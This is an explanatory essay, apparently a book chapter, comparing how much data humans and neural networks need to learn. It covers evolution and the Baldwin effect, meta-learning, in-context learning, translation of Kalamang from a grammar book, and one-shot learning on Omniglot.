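With switches, an organism that inherits some correct connections and no wrong ones has a chance of finding the rest. The original simulation had 1,000 organisms in each generation, each with 1,000 trials, and those that succeeded earlier were more likely to become parents (Houghton, 2024, *Cooperation as well as learning*). The table shows how the odds change if every gene that isn't a switch is correct.

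| Switches left to learn | Average trials needed | Chance of success within 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 32 | Almost 100% |

Each additional correct gene halves the average number of trials, so it brings success sooner and leads to more offspring. Selection can now favour improvements one gene at a time. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. The effect doesn't require organisms to pass on what they learn, because offspring inherit their parents' switches unset.

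At the start, half the genes were switches, a quarter were correct and a quarter were wrong. Only about three organisms in 1,000 would have had no wrong genes among their 20 (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). By about the twentieth generation, the wrong genes had disappeared, and the mix stayed at about 55% correct genes and 45% switches. An organism with nine switches needs 512 trials on average to find the correct settings, so there was little selection pressure to replace the remaining switches with correct genes.

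Learning reduced the number of organisms the search needed, but not the number of trials. Twenty generations of 1,000 organisms make 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million or so that a blind search would need. But with up to 1,000 trials each, they could have used 20 million trials, about 20 times the number of possible combinations. Hinton and Nowlan argued that a trial takes an animal much less time and energy than producing another animal.

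The effect also depends on the set-up. Fernando and colleagues report that Santos and others later found evolution without learning to be just as fast when half the genes were correct at the start. The same group later confirmed that learning helped under the original conditions. Hinton and Nowlan noted that the organism must be able to recognise the right combination when it finds it, so this ability has to evolve first. An innate reward could provide it in an animal.

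Evolution gave later organisms part of the answer, as the prior did in the puzzle of the 2²⁰ rules, but it did not improve how they learned. Every generation searched for the same correct combination by guessing at random. For evolution to favour a better learner, the tasks must change, as the sine waves did.

### Evolving networks that learn quickly

Fernando and colleagues also evolved networks that controlled a simulated cheetah. The cheetah had to run forwards in one 30-second episode and backwards in the next, and learn which direction to run from its rewards. In one version, offspring inherited their parent's starting parameters. In another, they inherited the parameters their parent had after learning, which is known as Lamarckian inheritance.

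Cheetahs that inherited what their parents had learned (Lamarckian inheritance) did worse. They only ran backwards, while those that began each episode from the inherited starting point learned to run either way. Evolution also raised the second group's learning rates to between 0.005 and 0.01, whereas the Lamarckian group's fell to about 0.00001. The researchers ran each version only once or twice. In another test, where the target speed rose slightly from one episode to the next, Lamarckian inheritance worked better, because what the cheetah had just learned was nearly right for the next episode. Discarding what the parents learned is therefore useful mainly when tasks vary widely.

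In the more recent *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) measured how much evolution can reduce the training a network needs. The networks learned facts, such as that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. In each generation, every network trained on the facts for 100 passes, and the three that then performed best became parents. Each offspring received a copy of its parent's parameters from before that training, with small random changes.

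After 4,000 generations, newborn networks were no better at the task than the first generation, but they learned it much faster. A network without evolution needed 1,597 passes to exceed 99% accuracy, and an evolved one needed 148. Ordinary networks also learn to separate plants from animals before they learn to separate birds from fish, while the evolved ones learned all these distinctions at once.

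With 100 networks in each generation, evolution used about 40 million passes through the facts to save each later network 1,449 passes. It would have to produce nearly 28,000 such networks to save as many passes as it used.

The journal eLife published the paper in August 2026 with an assessment that called the study useful and its evidence incomplete. One of the two reviewers pointed out that the offspring inherited every parameter, which a genome could not pass on. The same reviewer wanted a comparison without selection, in which a network trains briefly, undergoes random changes and trains again, to show how much selection had contributed. Evolution also used the same task throughout, so the result doesn't show that the networks would learn other things faster. The other reviewer thought the algorithm was largely a rediscovery of earlier methods, including that of Fernando and colleagues,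 and suggested that evolution might only have made the network's internal representations of all the items more distinct from one another. That would make the facts easier to learn without making the network a better learner in general.

How much each generation learns also affects how well evolution can select good starting points. Fernando and colleagues summarise *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* (Keesing and Stork, 1990), in which simulated evolution chose the starting connections of networks that read digits. Good starting connections gave almost no advantage for selection to act on when the networks learned too little, and none when they learned so much that every network succeeded from any starting point.

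### Practising on invented languages

Meta-learning can also give a network a prior that researchers have specified in advance. For *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) wrote a program that generates simple languages made of letters, such as one consisting of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The program combines a few basic operations, such as repeating a string, and is more likely to generate languages with short descriptions.

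The outer loop used 25,000 of these languages. For each one, a copy of the network trained on between 10 and 200 strings and was then tested on new ones. The researchers used the copy's errors to adjust the original network's starting parameters so that the next copy would learn better. They then tested the network on 56 new languages. An identical network without this preparation needed about ten times as many examples to do equally well. Ordinary pretraining on the same 25,000 languages worked much less well, which suggests that practice at learning helped more than exposure to the languages.

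The benefit for English was smaller. After training on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, the prepared network had a perplexity of 19.67 and the unprepared one 19.75. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the network is choosing between, so lower is better. The largest gain came when a small network was trained on only a thirty-second of the text, about 270,000 words. Preparation lowered its perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. The invented languages had at most ten symbols, so their limited benefit for English isn't surprising.

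*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the network acquired a prior. A Bayesian prior gives a probability to every hypothesis and keeps influencing the learner however long it trains. McCoy and Griffiths changed only the network's starting weights, and they stopped training on each new language after 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues let training continue, the network's errors on unseen strings rose.

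They also tested the network on a language in which some number of As must be followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples containing up to 16 As, it could predict where a string should end only up to 38 As. With 100,000 examples, it reached 45. The Bayesian program that McCoy and Griffiths had used for comparison learned the actual rule, which works for any number. The original test did not reveal this difference because it covered only the 25 most common strings, which are short.

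The starting point is still a prior in the broader sense, and it did reduce the number of examples needed. But the criticism shows that a network can learn quickly without finding the general rule. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, offer a simpler explanation, which is that such networks gain useful mechanisms, such as a counter. They found that practice on a single invented language could help as much as practice on 5,000 if it forced the network to develop such a mechanism.

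The prior fit in a 21-kilobyte file of code that generated all the practice languages. The visibly preserved part of the human genome could hold about 4,000 such files. But like Zador's one-sentence rule for Go, the file doesn't replace the practice. A newborn that inherited it would still have to work through thousands of invented languages before benefiting. McCoy and Griffiths don't claim that humans acquired their own priors this way.

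### Matching people on new instructions

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) compared a meta-trained network with people at following instructions in an invented language. If "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "do the previous thing three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. Twenty-five adults studied 14 examples and then interpreted ten new instructions, which often combined words in unfamiliar ways.

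The network had only 1.4 million parameters. It was trained on 100,000 sets of examples, each with its own randomly generated rules, so memorising a word's meaning in one set did not help with the next. Its parameters stayed fixed during the test, so it had to infer the new rules from the examples in its input. People gave the correct answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%.

The scores match closely partly because of how the network was trained. Lake and Baroni wanted to model human mistakes as well as successes, so they included typical human errors in some of the practice answers, at about the rate people make them. When the network gave its most probable answer instead of randomly sampling its answers, the best version got everything right. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary network can acquire this skill, which critics of neural networks had long doubted.

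Meta-training also improved performance on standard tests. In one, the network sees a new verb used once and must then use it in longer commands. A network of the same type failed 99% of the time without meta-training and 0.22% of the time with it. But the meta-trained network learned fast only on tasks that resembled its practice, and it failed every time when a standard test required longer answers than it had practised.

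Lake and Baroni say this training is not a realistic model of childhood, though they suggest children may also become better at combining words through practice. The adults had decades of experience with language but had not practised 100,000 invented languages. We can't tell from the experiment whether their ability came from evolution or childhood.

### Where the analogy breaks down

In *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein describe evolution as a blind process that fits organisms to their surroundings. They argue that brains and large artificial networks learn in a similar way, by adjusting a huge number of connections to fit a huge number of observations. Both handle new cases by interpolating between familiar ones instead of finding simple rules. If so, a person who learns from one example is drawing on a great deal of earlier fitting, which is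 a reason to count that fitting when comparing people with neural networks.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution and AI training differ in kind. He is responding to predictions that AI systems will suddenly leap ahead in ability as humans did, but his argument also matters for counting data. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Then the animal dies and everything it learned is lost, while evolution has taken one small step. In pretraining, by contrast, each update to a network's parameters builds on all the previous ones.

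By this reasoning, pretraining is more like one very long life than like evolution. Both can produce a fast learner, but pretraining retains much more information from experience. Selection also favors any trait that leads to more offspring, and traits such as a thicker coat may do this without improving learning. Only a small part of the little information that evolution retains is therefore available for improving learning.

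None of the evolutionary experiments reproduces all of these conditions. Fernando and colleagues used varied tasks, and Midler and Vazquez used a single task, but in both studies offspring inherited a full set of starting parameters. Shuvaev's group used a small genome but copied learned connections back into it. Nobody has yet shown how much faster learning becomes when a small genome evolves across many tasks and learned connections are not copied back into it.

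Humans also pass on what they learn through culture. Pope estimates that even if culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. A child benefits when an adult explains in a minute what took centuries to discover. A language model benefits too, because its training text records the same culture. Culture therefore helps explain why people today know more than their distant ancestors, but it doesn't obviously give a child an advantage over a model.

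### Does the researchers' search count?

The trial and error behind designs such as BabyZWM is also an outer loop. Researchers discard most of the networks they train but keep a recipe for the next one, much as an animal dies but passes on its genes. In this respect, their search resembles evolution more closely than pretraining does.

The search can pass on information that a network's training data does not contain. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained their network without any human language, but they chose the settings of their sequence generator by checking how well the resulting networks predicted real languages. McCoy and Griffiths started with someone else's program for inventing languages and replaced its basic operations after finding that 94% of its languages contained only one string. They also chose an older type of network because the newer transformer gained less from the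 practice.

A search that only picks the best of n designs passes on at most log₂ n bits of information, or about 20 bits for a million designs. Researchers can add much more information, because they study why a design failed and draw on what they already know. Even so, the resulting code is usually far shorter than a genome.

The computation behind the search is harder to estimate. Pope doubts that all of OpenAI's tuning for GPT-4, its 2023 language model, used as much computation as the final training run. OpenAI had predicted some of the model's performance from versions trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. But Pope's comparison covers only one company's work on one model, and GPT-4 also relied on decades of earlier research. The researchers had brains shaped by evolution and had learned during childhood, so a full account of what it took to produce GPT-4 would have to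 include human evolution as well.

Evolution and the researchers' search therefore count toward what it takes to produce a learner, but not toward what it takes that learner to pick up one more skill. To compare what two learners do with their own data, we can treat the genome and the network's design as priors and start counting at birth and at the first training step. The ancestors of Hinton and Nowlan's organisms, for example, may have used 20 million trials, but each organism inherited only about 11 correct settings and had to find the other nine itself. Pretraining data still counts under this rule, because the network learns from it directly and keeps the result in its parameters.

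## Is learning inside the prompt the fair match for human learning?

A language model looks like a very slow learner if we count its pretraining. Some people argue that pretraining is instead the counterpart of evolution, and that the model's own learning begins with the prompt. On this view, we should compare a person studying a new task with a model that receives the same material as text while its parameters stay fixed.

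Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Like Zador, he thinks evolution builds a great deal into animals, such as a newborn zebra's ability to run. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate documents from the internet, which also produces a starting point with a lot built in. Karpathy thinks this training gives the network knowledge and, separately, internal procedures, including the ones it uses to learn from a prompt. He suspects networks rely too heavily on the knowledge, and would like to remove much of it and keep the procedures.

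Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that the genome must encode algorithms that do some of the learning during life, but he defended pretraining as the version of evolution that engineers can carry out.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested a looser match in Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He places each machine phase between two human ones.

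| Version | Pretraining corresponds to | Learning in the prompt corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Strict proposal | Evolution | Everything a person learns in life |
| Karpathy | A poor substitute for evolution | Working memory |
| Amodei | Something between evolution and a person's learning | Something between long-term and short-term human learning |

The strict proposal leaves out all the pretraining data. Amodei's version would leave out some of it, but his account doesn't determine how much. He accepts that models need far more text than people do and calls this a genuine puzzle, though he guesses it may not matter.

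### Learning with fixed parameters

A network can learn from its prompt while its parameters stay the same, much as a program that fits straight lines to data can draw a different line for each set of points without any change to its code. Amodei recalls giving a language model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern roughly as such a program would.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks whose attention layers let each token draw on information from earlier tokens. The simplest way to learn from a prompt is to copy from it. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues identified components of transformers that do this, which they called induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a story introduces "Mila Dransfield" and later mentions "Mila", the model can predict "Dransfield"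 even if the name never appeared in its training data.

Copying can't explain how a model handles a case that the prompt doesn't contain. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use the example of a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 continues with "Polish", not "a physicist". In their account, the model behaves as if it were working out which task the examples have in common:

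P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

Suppose the model initially assigns a rival task 1,000 times the probability of naming nationalities, and each example is four times as probable if the task is naming nationalities than if it is the rival. After five examples the two tasks are about equally probable, and after ten, naming nationalities is about 1,000 times as probable as the rival.

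Such a prompt is a strange document, because a biography normally moves from nationality to occupation, not to another person. Xie and colleagues proved that the examples still identify the right task if each one provides more evidence about it than the strange format obscures. They also trained small networks on invented text in which a hidden pattern ran through each document. The networks learned to learn from prompts, and they needed the hidden patterns to do so.

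The proof assumes that the task in the prompt is one of the tasks that generated the training text. If it isn't, the model is in the same position as the learner whose list of 8 rules lacked the correct one. Transformers may not have this limit. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later work in which they handled kinds of mathematical function that were absent from pretraining.

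Language models may not be Bayesian. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner can't expect its predictions to drift in a particular direction as more examples arrive. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate this requirement.

### Gradient descent inside the network

Engineers call the small, error-reducing steps of ordinary training gradient descent. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that an attention layer can produce the same result without changing any parameters. Take the rule y = W × x, where the learner has to find W and starts from zero. After one step of size η (eta) on N examples, it has:

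W = (η / N) × sum of (yᵢ × xᵢ)

Its prediction for a new x is therefore:

Prediction = (η / N) × sum of yᵢ × (xᵢ × x)

The second formula doesn't use W. It adds up the known answers, weighting each by the product of its input and the new input. A simplified attention layer can do this. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step of 0.4, gradient descent gives W = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so it predicts 6 when x is 3. The attention layer calculates 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6.

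Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a network with a single layer of this kind on a stream of random tasks. Its predictions were almost the same as those from one step of gradient descent. Deeper networks learned a refinement that worked better than plain gradient descent.

Researchers still dispute whether language models learn from a prompt through something like gradient descent. The experiments by von Oswald and colleagues used simple number problems instead of text, and their main result leaves out a standard part of the attention layer. They expect gradient descent to explain only part of a complex process, and say it may be one of many possible mechanisms. When Patel said that learning from a prompt isn't gradient descent, Karpathy replied that the network may well run something like it internally, but that nobody knows.

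If he is right, a model learns quickly from a prompt because pretraining has already given it a prior, in the broad sense. Its procedure for learning from the prompt would not be fundamentally better than the one that needed trillions of tokens.

### Data that rewards paying attention

Nobody designed language models to learn from prompts, so something in their training must encourage it. To find out what, Chan and colleagues varied the training data in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). Models learned from prompts when items came in bursts rather than evenly spread, and when there were many rare items. The ability was stronger when an item's meaning could change. *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos* (2023) points out that language and video both have these properties. A child's experience probably has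 them too. For example, zebras come up many times during a visit to the zoo and hardly ever on other days.

This is probably because such data makes memorising less useful. If a word is rare or changes meaning, a network predicts better by checking how the current document uses it. The random rules in Lake and Baroni's practice sets had the same effect. In Chan and colleagues' first experiments, networks either learned from context or stored what they learned in their parameters, but not both.

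They also found that natural-looking data produced the ability to learn inside the prompt in transformers but not in recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time. Yet Xie and colleagues produced it in recurrent networks trained on their invented text. So the ability doesn't require a transformer, though a network's design affects which data will produce it.

### One grammar book

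A fair test of learning from a prompt needs material the model can't already know. Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, has almost no presence on the web. Tanzer and colleagues built a test from a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. The model gets this material in its prompt and has to translate new sentences.

A person took the test as well. According to NLP News, in *True Zero-shot MT*, Garrett Tanzer read the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated over several weeks with the example sentences and the internet to help him. The scores measure how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, give these results for English into Kalamang:

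| Translator | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with no material | 17.4 |
| Best result in the original study | 45.8 |
| Human | 57.0 |
| GPT-4.1 with the grammar and example sentences | 58.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole grammar | 59.1 |

So the best models did about as well as a person with much the same material, which is good evidence for the proposal, at least for one new skill. But the comparison is rough. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, object that there were only 50 test sentences in each direction, all short and easy. They also note that the human could learn from the test sentences as he worked, which would have raised his score but not the models'.

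Aycock and colleagues then separated the book's translated examples from its explanations and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model. Their scoring also depends on word order, so their scores can't be compared with those above.

| Material | Length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
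| Examples only | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples take up less than a fifth of the book but accounted for most of the improvement in scores. Translations into Kalamang scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because scores closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. Shaw and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4.1, which scored 44.7 with the grammar alone and 56.7 with example sentences alone. Adding the grammar to the sentences raised the score by only 1.5 points, well within the margin of error.

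Aycock and colleagues also used about 1,200 of the examples to fine-tune a small translation model, rather than putting them in a prompt. The model scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. It did worse into English, at 28.6. It could already translate many other languages, so it too had a strong prior.

Shaw and colleagues tested whether a person gets more out of a grammar book's explanations than a language model does. They used Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers in and around Nigeria. They scanned a 373-page grammar that nobody had digitised before, and gave it and a dictionary to a linguist who had no significant knowledge of the language. He translated 102 sentences and scored 19.3. GPT-4.1 scored 19.2 with the dictionary and the book's example sentences, and 17.7 with the dictionary and the full book. Native speakers seldom found the linguist's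 or the model's sentences as natural as a native translation. These results show no sign of a human advantage in using grammatical rules, but they cover only one linguist, and he never tried the task with the examples alone.

Models have trouble with formal rules when there are many of them. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested models with precise grammars that pair the sentences of two languages. Some models did well when a grammar covered a few hundred words, but performance fell sharply as the grammar approached the several thousand words needed for a human language.

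In June 2026 Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* that training on other languages can improve how a model uses reference material in its prompt to translate a new one. A model with 4 billion parameters practised translating with dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages in its prompt, and was rewarded according to each translation's score. It practised on seven little-documented languages and four varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language, but not on Kalamang. Its score for translating into Kalamang rose from 26 to 35. The score was 8 points lower in a version trained and tested without the dictionary entries, 7 lower without the example sentences and 1.5 lower without the grammar passages.

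These scores are far below GPT-4.1's, but they come from a much smaller model that was given only a few extracts at a time. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

### A learned agent and a learning agent

Training can produce a network that cannot itself learn. For example, a chess network with fixed parameters may beat every human player and still fall into the same trap repeatedly. Someone who makes this objection can accept that pretraining resembles evolution, but will doubt that learning from a prompt resembles learning during a lifetime, because the prompt may only bring out something the network already learned.

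The Marie Curie example fits this description well, since GPT-3's training text presumably included her nationality. The Kalamang example doesn't fit, because GPT-4.1 could barely translate the language without the material in the prompt, so it must have taken the words and their meanings from there. The model already had general skills, such as looking up a word or imitating the structure of an example, but so did the linguist who worked on Kanuri.

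Šnajdr and colleagues show that having learned something is separate from being able to learn. They trained a second copy of their model on the same languages and prompts, but had it imitate correct translations instead of rewarding it for good ones. The table shows average scores with the full material in the prompt.

| Training after pretraining | Romansh varieties it had practised | Five unfamiliar languages, including Kalamang |
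|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 18 |
| Imitating correct translations | 60 | 9 |
| Reward for good translations | 52 | 27 |

The copy trained by imitation retained more from its training but was the worse learner. Without any reference material, it still scored 46 on the practised varieties, so it had stored much of its knowledge of them in its parameters. The rewarded copy fell to 30. A test on familiar material would have wrongly ranked the imitation copy as the better learner, so the test material has to be new.

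The objection still applies to learning that goes beyond what the network has practised. Lake and Baroni's network, for example, could learn new words from its input but could not give answers longer than those it had practised. A model that can learn from a prompt may therefore be a learner on some kinds of task and only the product of earlier learning on others.

### After the prompt ends

Tanzer presumably still remembers some Kalamang, but a model that translated it yesterday carries nothing over to today's conversation, so someone has to supply the book again. Patel raised this problem with Amodei by describing his video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. He said models choose clips from a transcript passably well, but he can't help them improve over time as he could with an employee.

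Amodei replied that this doesn't seem to be what holds models back in programming. Patel suggested that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory that few other jobs have. Amodei answered that in such a case the prompt can replace learning on the job. A programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model can load the code into its prompt. But an editor's sense of what an audience enjoys is mostly not written down.

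The simplest way to keep what a model has learned is to save the text and load it again, but the model then has to work everything out again each time. Researchers have tried to make the result last, using Kalamang as one of their tests. *Cartridges* (2025) prepares a compact, reusable representation of a long text in advance. *SIEVE* (2026) trains the contents of such material into the model's parameters. Lee and colleagues trained models to reprocess recent text periodically, for a similar purpose. All these methods require extra processing after the model receives the text, so a comparison with people should count that processing as part of learning, just as it should count the repeated passes in BabyLM.

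Prompts are also limited in size. Amodei describes learning in the prompt as like learning on the job, but a little weaker and more short-term, and notes that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. By Patel's earlier count of 2,000 words an hour, a million tokens is about a month of language. The 20 million words that an average child hears by age three would fill at least twenty such prompts. Amodei says longer prompts are a matter of engineering, and that models get worse with long text when they were trained on shorter text. However, more material doesn't always help. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) cites experiments with hundreds of examples in which the largest number did not give the best results.

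The frozen parameters also contain far more than a prompt can add, but the model stores much more data per token of its prompt than per token of its training text. Patel gave Karpathy figures for Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Its parameters store an average of about 0.07 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. In use, the model keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its prompt, or 35 million times as much. Patel wondered whether this helps explain why models seem more intelligent when they work from a prompt. Karpathy compared what a network remembers from training to a hazy recollection of a book read a year ago, and the prompt to working memory.

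Llama 3 stores 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its prompt, so the data for about 440,000 tokens would take up as much memory as all its parameters. But the network calculates this data from the text, so the data can't contain more new information than the text. At 4 bits a token, a million tokens contain half a megabyte of information, while the parameters take up 140 gigabytes, 280,000 times as much. In people, by contrast, experience supplies much of the detail in the brain's connections, because the genome can't specify most of them.

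This is a serious problem for the strict proposal, which treats a prompt as equivalent to a whole life. It matters much less if the prompt stands for a single task. At the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate, Tanzer took in no more than 45 kilobytes during ten hours with the grammar, and that is also tiny compared with what his brain already held. Both he and the models relied on a great deal of earlier learning and added a little to it. The Kalamang test is therefore a reasonable comparison of how much new material each needs to learn one more task, but it doesn't justify leaving out the model's pretraining while counting Tanzer's childhood.

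### Training for each tool

Patel pointed out to Amodei that companies build special practice environments to teach models to use particular programs, such as Slack. If models learn so well from prompts, their developers should be able to give them a manual instead. Patel was developing an objection he associates with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need separate training for Excel, PowerPoint and a web browser.

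Amodei, who said he could speak only for Anthropic, said the aim there is to train the model on enough different skills that it generalises to others, rather than to cover every skill. He compared this with early language models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of literary text, and it did not generalise well to other kinds of text. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web, and the model began to generalise.

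In the translation experiments, rewarded practice on eleven languages and varieties improved performance on five others, so practice can make a model better at learning from prompts, at least on a small scale. The effect depends on the kind of training, because imitating correct translations of the same sentences made the model worse on four of the five. We therefore can't tell from the practice environments alone whether models are poor at learning from prompts or whether developers are using the practice to make them better at it. To find out, we would have to test the trained models on programs that none of the environments covered, and give people the same manuals.

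## Who learns a new concept better from one example?

The Kalamang translators had a whole book to learn from, but people are better known for learning from one or a few examples of a new word, letter, object or puzzle. On tasks this small, researchers can give people and machines nearly the same examples, so the main differences left are the learners themselves and their earlier experience.

### Learning a word in one hearing

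In 1978 the psychologists Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett described introducing a new colour word to three- and four-year-olds at a nursery school. There were two trays, one red and one olive green, and an adult asked each child to fetch the chromium tray, not the red one. The child could bring the right tray without knowing the word. Many children later remembered something about "chromium", such as that it named a colour, but took much longer to work out which colour. Psychologists call the quick first guess fast mapping.

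*Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) cites research in which infants learned a word from a single exposure and still knew it a week later. But the nursery-school children already knew what trays were, had names for other colours, and understood the hint about red, so they lacked only one name. Frank's finding that word learning accelerates in early childhood also suggests that a younger child would have needed more help.

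### Three Dalmatians

In 2007 Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum reported experiments on how far adults and preschool children extend a new word. Someone who hears "fep" applied to one Dalmatian often uses it for other dogs too. Someone who hears it applied to three Dalmatians mostly keeps it for Dalmatians, while dogs of three different breeds suggest that it means any dog.

The learner in the puzzle of the 2²⁰ rules would not behave like this, because it only strikes out rules that an example contradicts, and "dog" fits three Dalmatians as well as it fits one. Xu and Tenenbaum's explanation adds an assumption about where examples come from. If the speaker picks them at random from everything the word covers, then:

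P(n examples | meaning) = (1 / number of things the word covers)ⁿ

Suppose one dog in 20 is a Dalmatian, and the learner starts out thinking a new word is 40 times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian", since people talk about dogs more often than about breeds. A single example is 20 times as likely to be a Dalmatian if the word means "Dalmatian" as if it means "dog", so after one Dalmatian "dog" is still ahead by 2 to 1. Three Dalmatians are 20³ = 8,000 times as likely, which puts "Dalmatian" ahead by 200 to 1. If the speaker could only point to dogs in a kennel of Dalmatians, every example would be a Dalmatian under either meaning, so the learner should not narrow the meaning.

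In 2011 John Spencer and colleagues disputed the finding, reporting that the effect depended on showing the examples all at once. Molly Lewis and Michael Frank later ran 12 experiments and traced the disagreement to the order of the trials. They found the effect whether the examples appeared together or one by one.

The calculation also needs a list of possible meanings, which Xu and Tenenbaum built from adults' judgements of how similar the objects were. Their account therefore explains how a learner can learn a lot from three examples, but it assumes she has already learned about dogs and animals from years of experience.

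### One letter among twenty

In *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum review a test of one-example learning that they released in 2015. The test uses Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people (*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, 2016). The learner sees one drawing of a new character and has to find the same character among 20 drawn by another person, all from the same alphabet. The full test has 400 such choices, according to *AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning* (2019).

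People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time. They answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy, so they could probably have done better. The researchers' own model, Bayesian Program Learning, which is not a neural network, chose wrongly 3.3% of the time. It represents a character as a small program that draws it with pen strokes. Given one image, it infers which strokes probably produced it, then picks the candidate that those strokes best explain. It can also run the program to draw the character again. Judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

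All the machines practised on other alphabets before the test. The standard practice set has 964 characters from 30 alphabets, or about 19,000 drawings. Most people learn to read and write only one or a few alphabets, so the researchers also provided two smaller sets of five alphabets, with about 146 characters and 2,900 drawings each. Some engineers instead enlarged the standard set by rotating each character in quarter turns and counting every rotation as a new character. The table gives error rates on the original test.

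| Machine | Practice on 5 alphabets | Practice on 30 alphabets | 30 alphabets plus rotated characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning | 4.3% and 4.0% | 3.3% | Not reported |
| Simple image network (2015) | 23.2% | 13.5% | Not reported |
| Siamese network (2015) | Not reported | Not reported | 8.0% |
| Prototypical network | 30.1% | 13.7% | 6.0% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | Not reported | Not reported | 1.5% |

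The Siamese network and the attentive comparator also trained on distorted copies of the drawings. The prototypical network uses meta-learning, like Lake and Baroni's network for invented instructions. When trained on only five alphabets, it made about seven times as many errors as Bayesian Program Learning. But it learned only from finished drawings, while Bayesian Program Learning also learned from recordings of people's pen movements and had built-in assumptions about how strokes combine.

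Much of the later progress was on an easier test, introduced by *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*. This test mixes characters from different alphabets, so the wrong answers look less like the right one, and it allows practice on 4,800 characters, including rotated ones. The prototypical network's 4.0% error rate on this test looks similar to the human rate, but it comes from a different task. In 2021, *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* still reported that Bayesian Program Learning had the best result on the original test without enlarged practice data.

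Networks have improved more at drawing. In 2019 Lake and colleagues doubted that any network's new examples of a written character could pass for a person's. In *Latent Representation Matters* (2024), Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues gave image generators suitable built-in biases and found that the generators' sketches from one example were nearly as recognisable and original as people's.

Five alphabets may be a fair estimate of a person's experience with writing, but they leave out everything else a person has seen. The 30% error rate therefore shows how well a network with almost no visual experience learns from one example. A network first trained on a million photographs would be a better comparison for an adult.

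### A hundred looks at a new object

Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran that comparison in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* Seventy adults learned to tell apart pairs of unfamiliar computer-generated objects, 64 pairs in all. On each trial, a participant saw one of the two objects for a fifth of a second, pressed one of two keys, and found out whether the choice was right. The object's size, angle, position and background varied from trial to trial, and no picture appeared twice.

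People could only guess on the first trial, but by the second they were right 65% of the time. They needed four examples to reach 75%, and by the hundredth trial they were at 87%.

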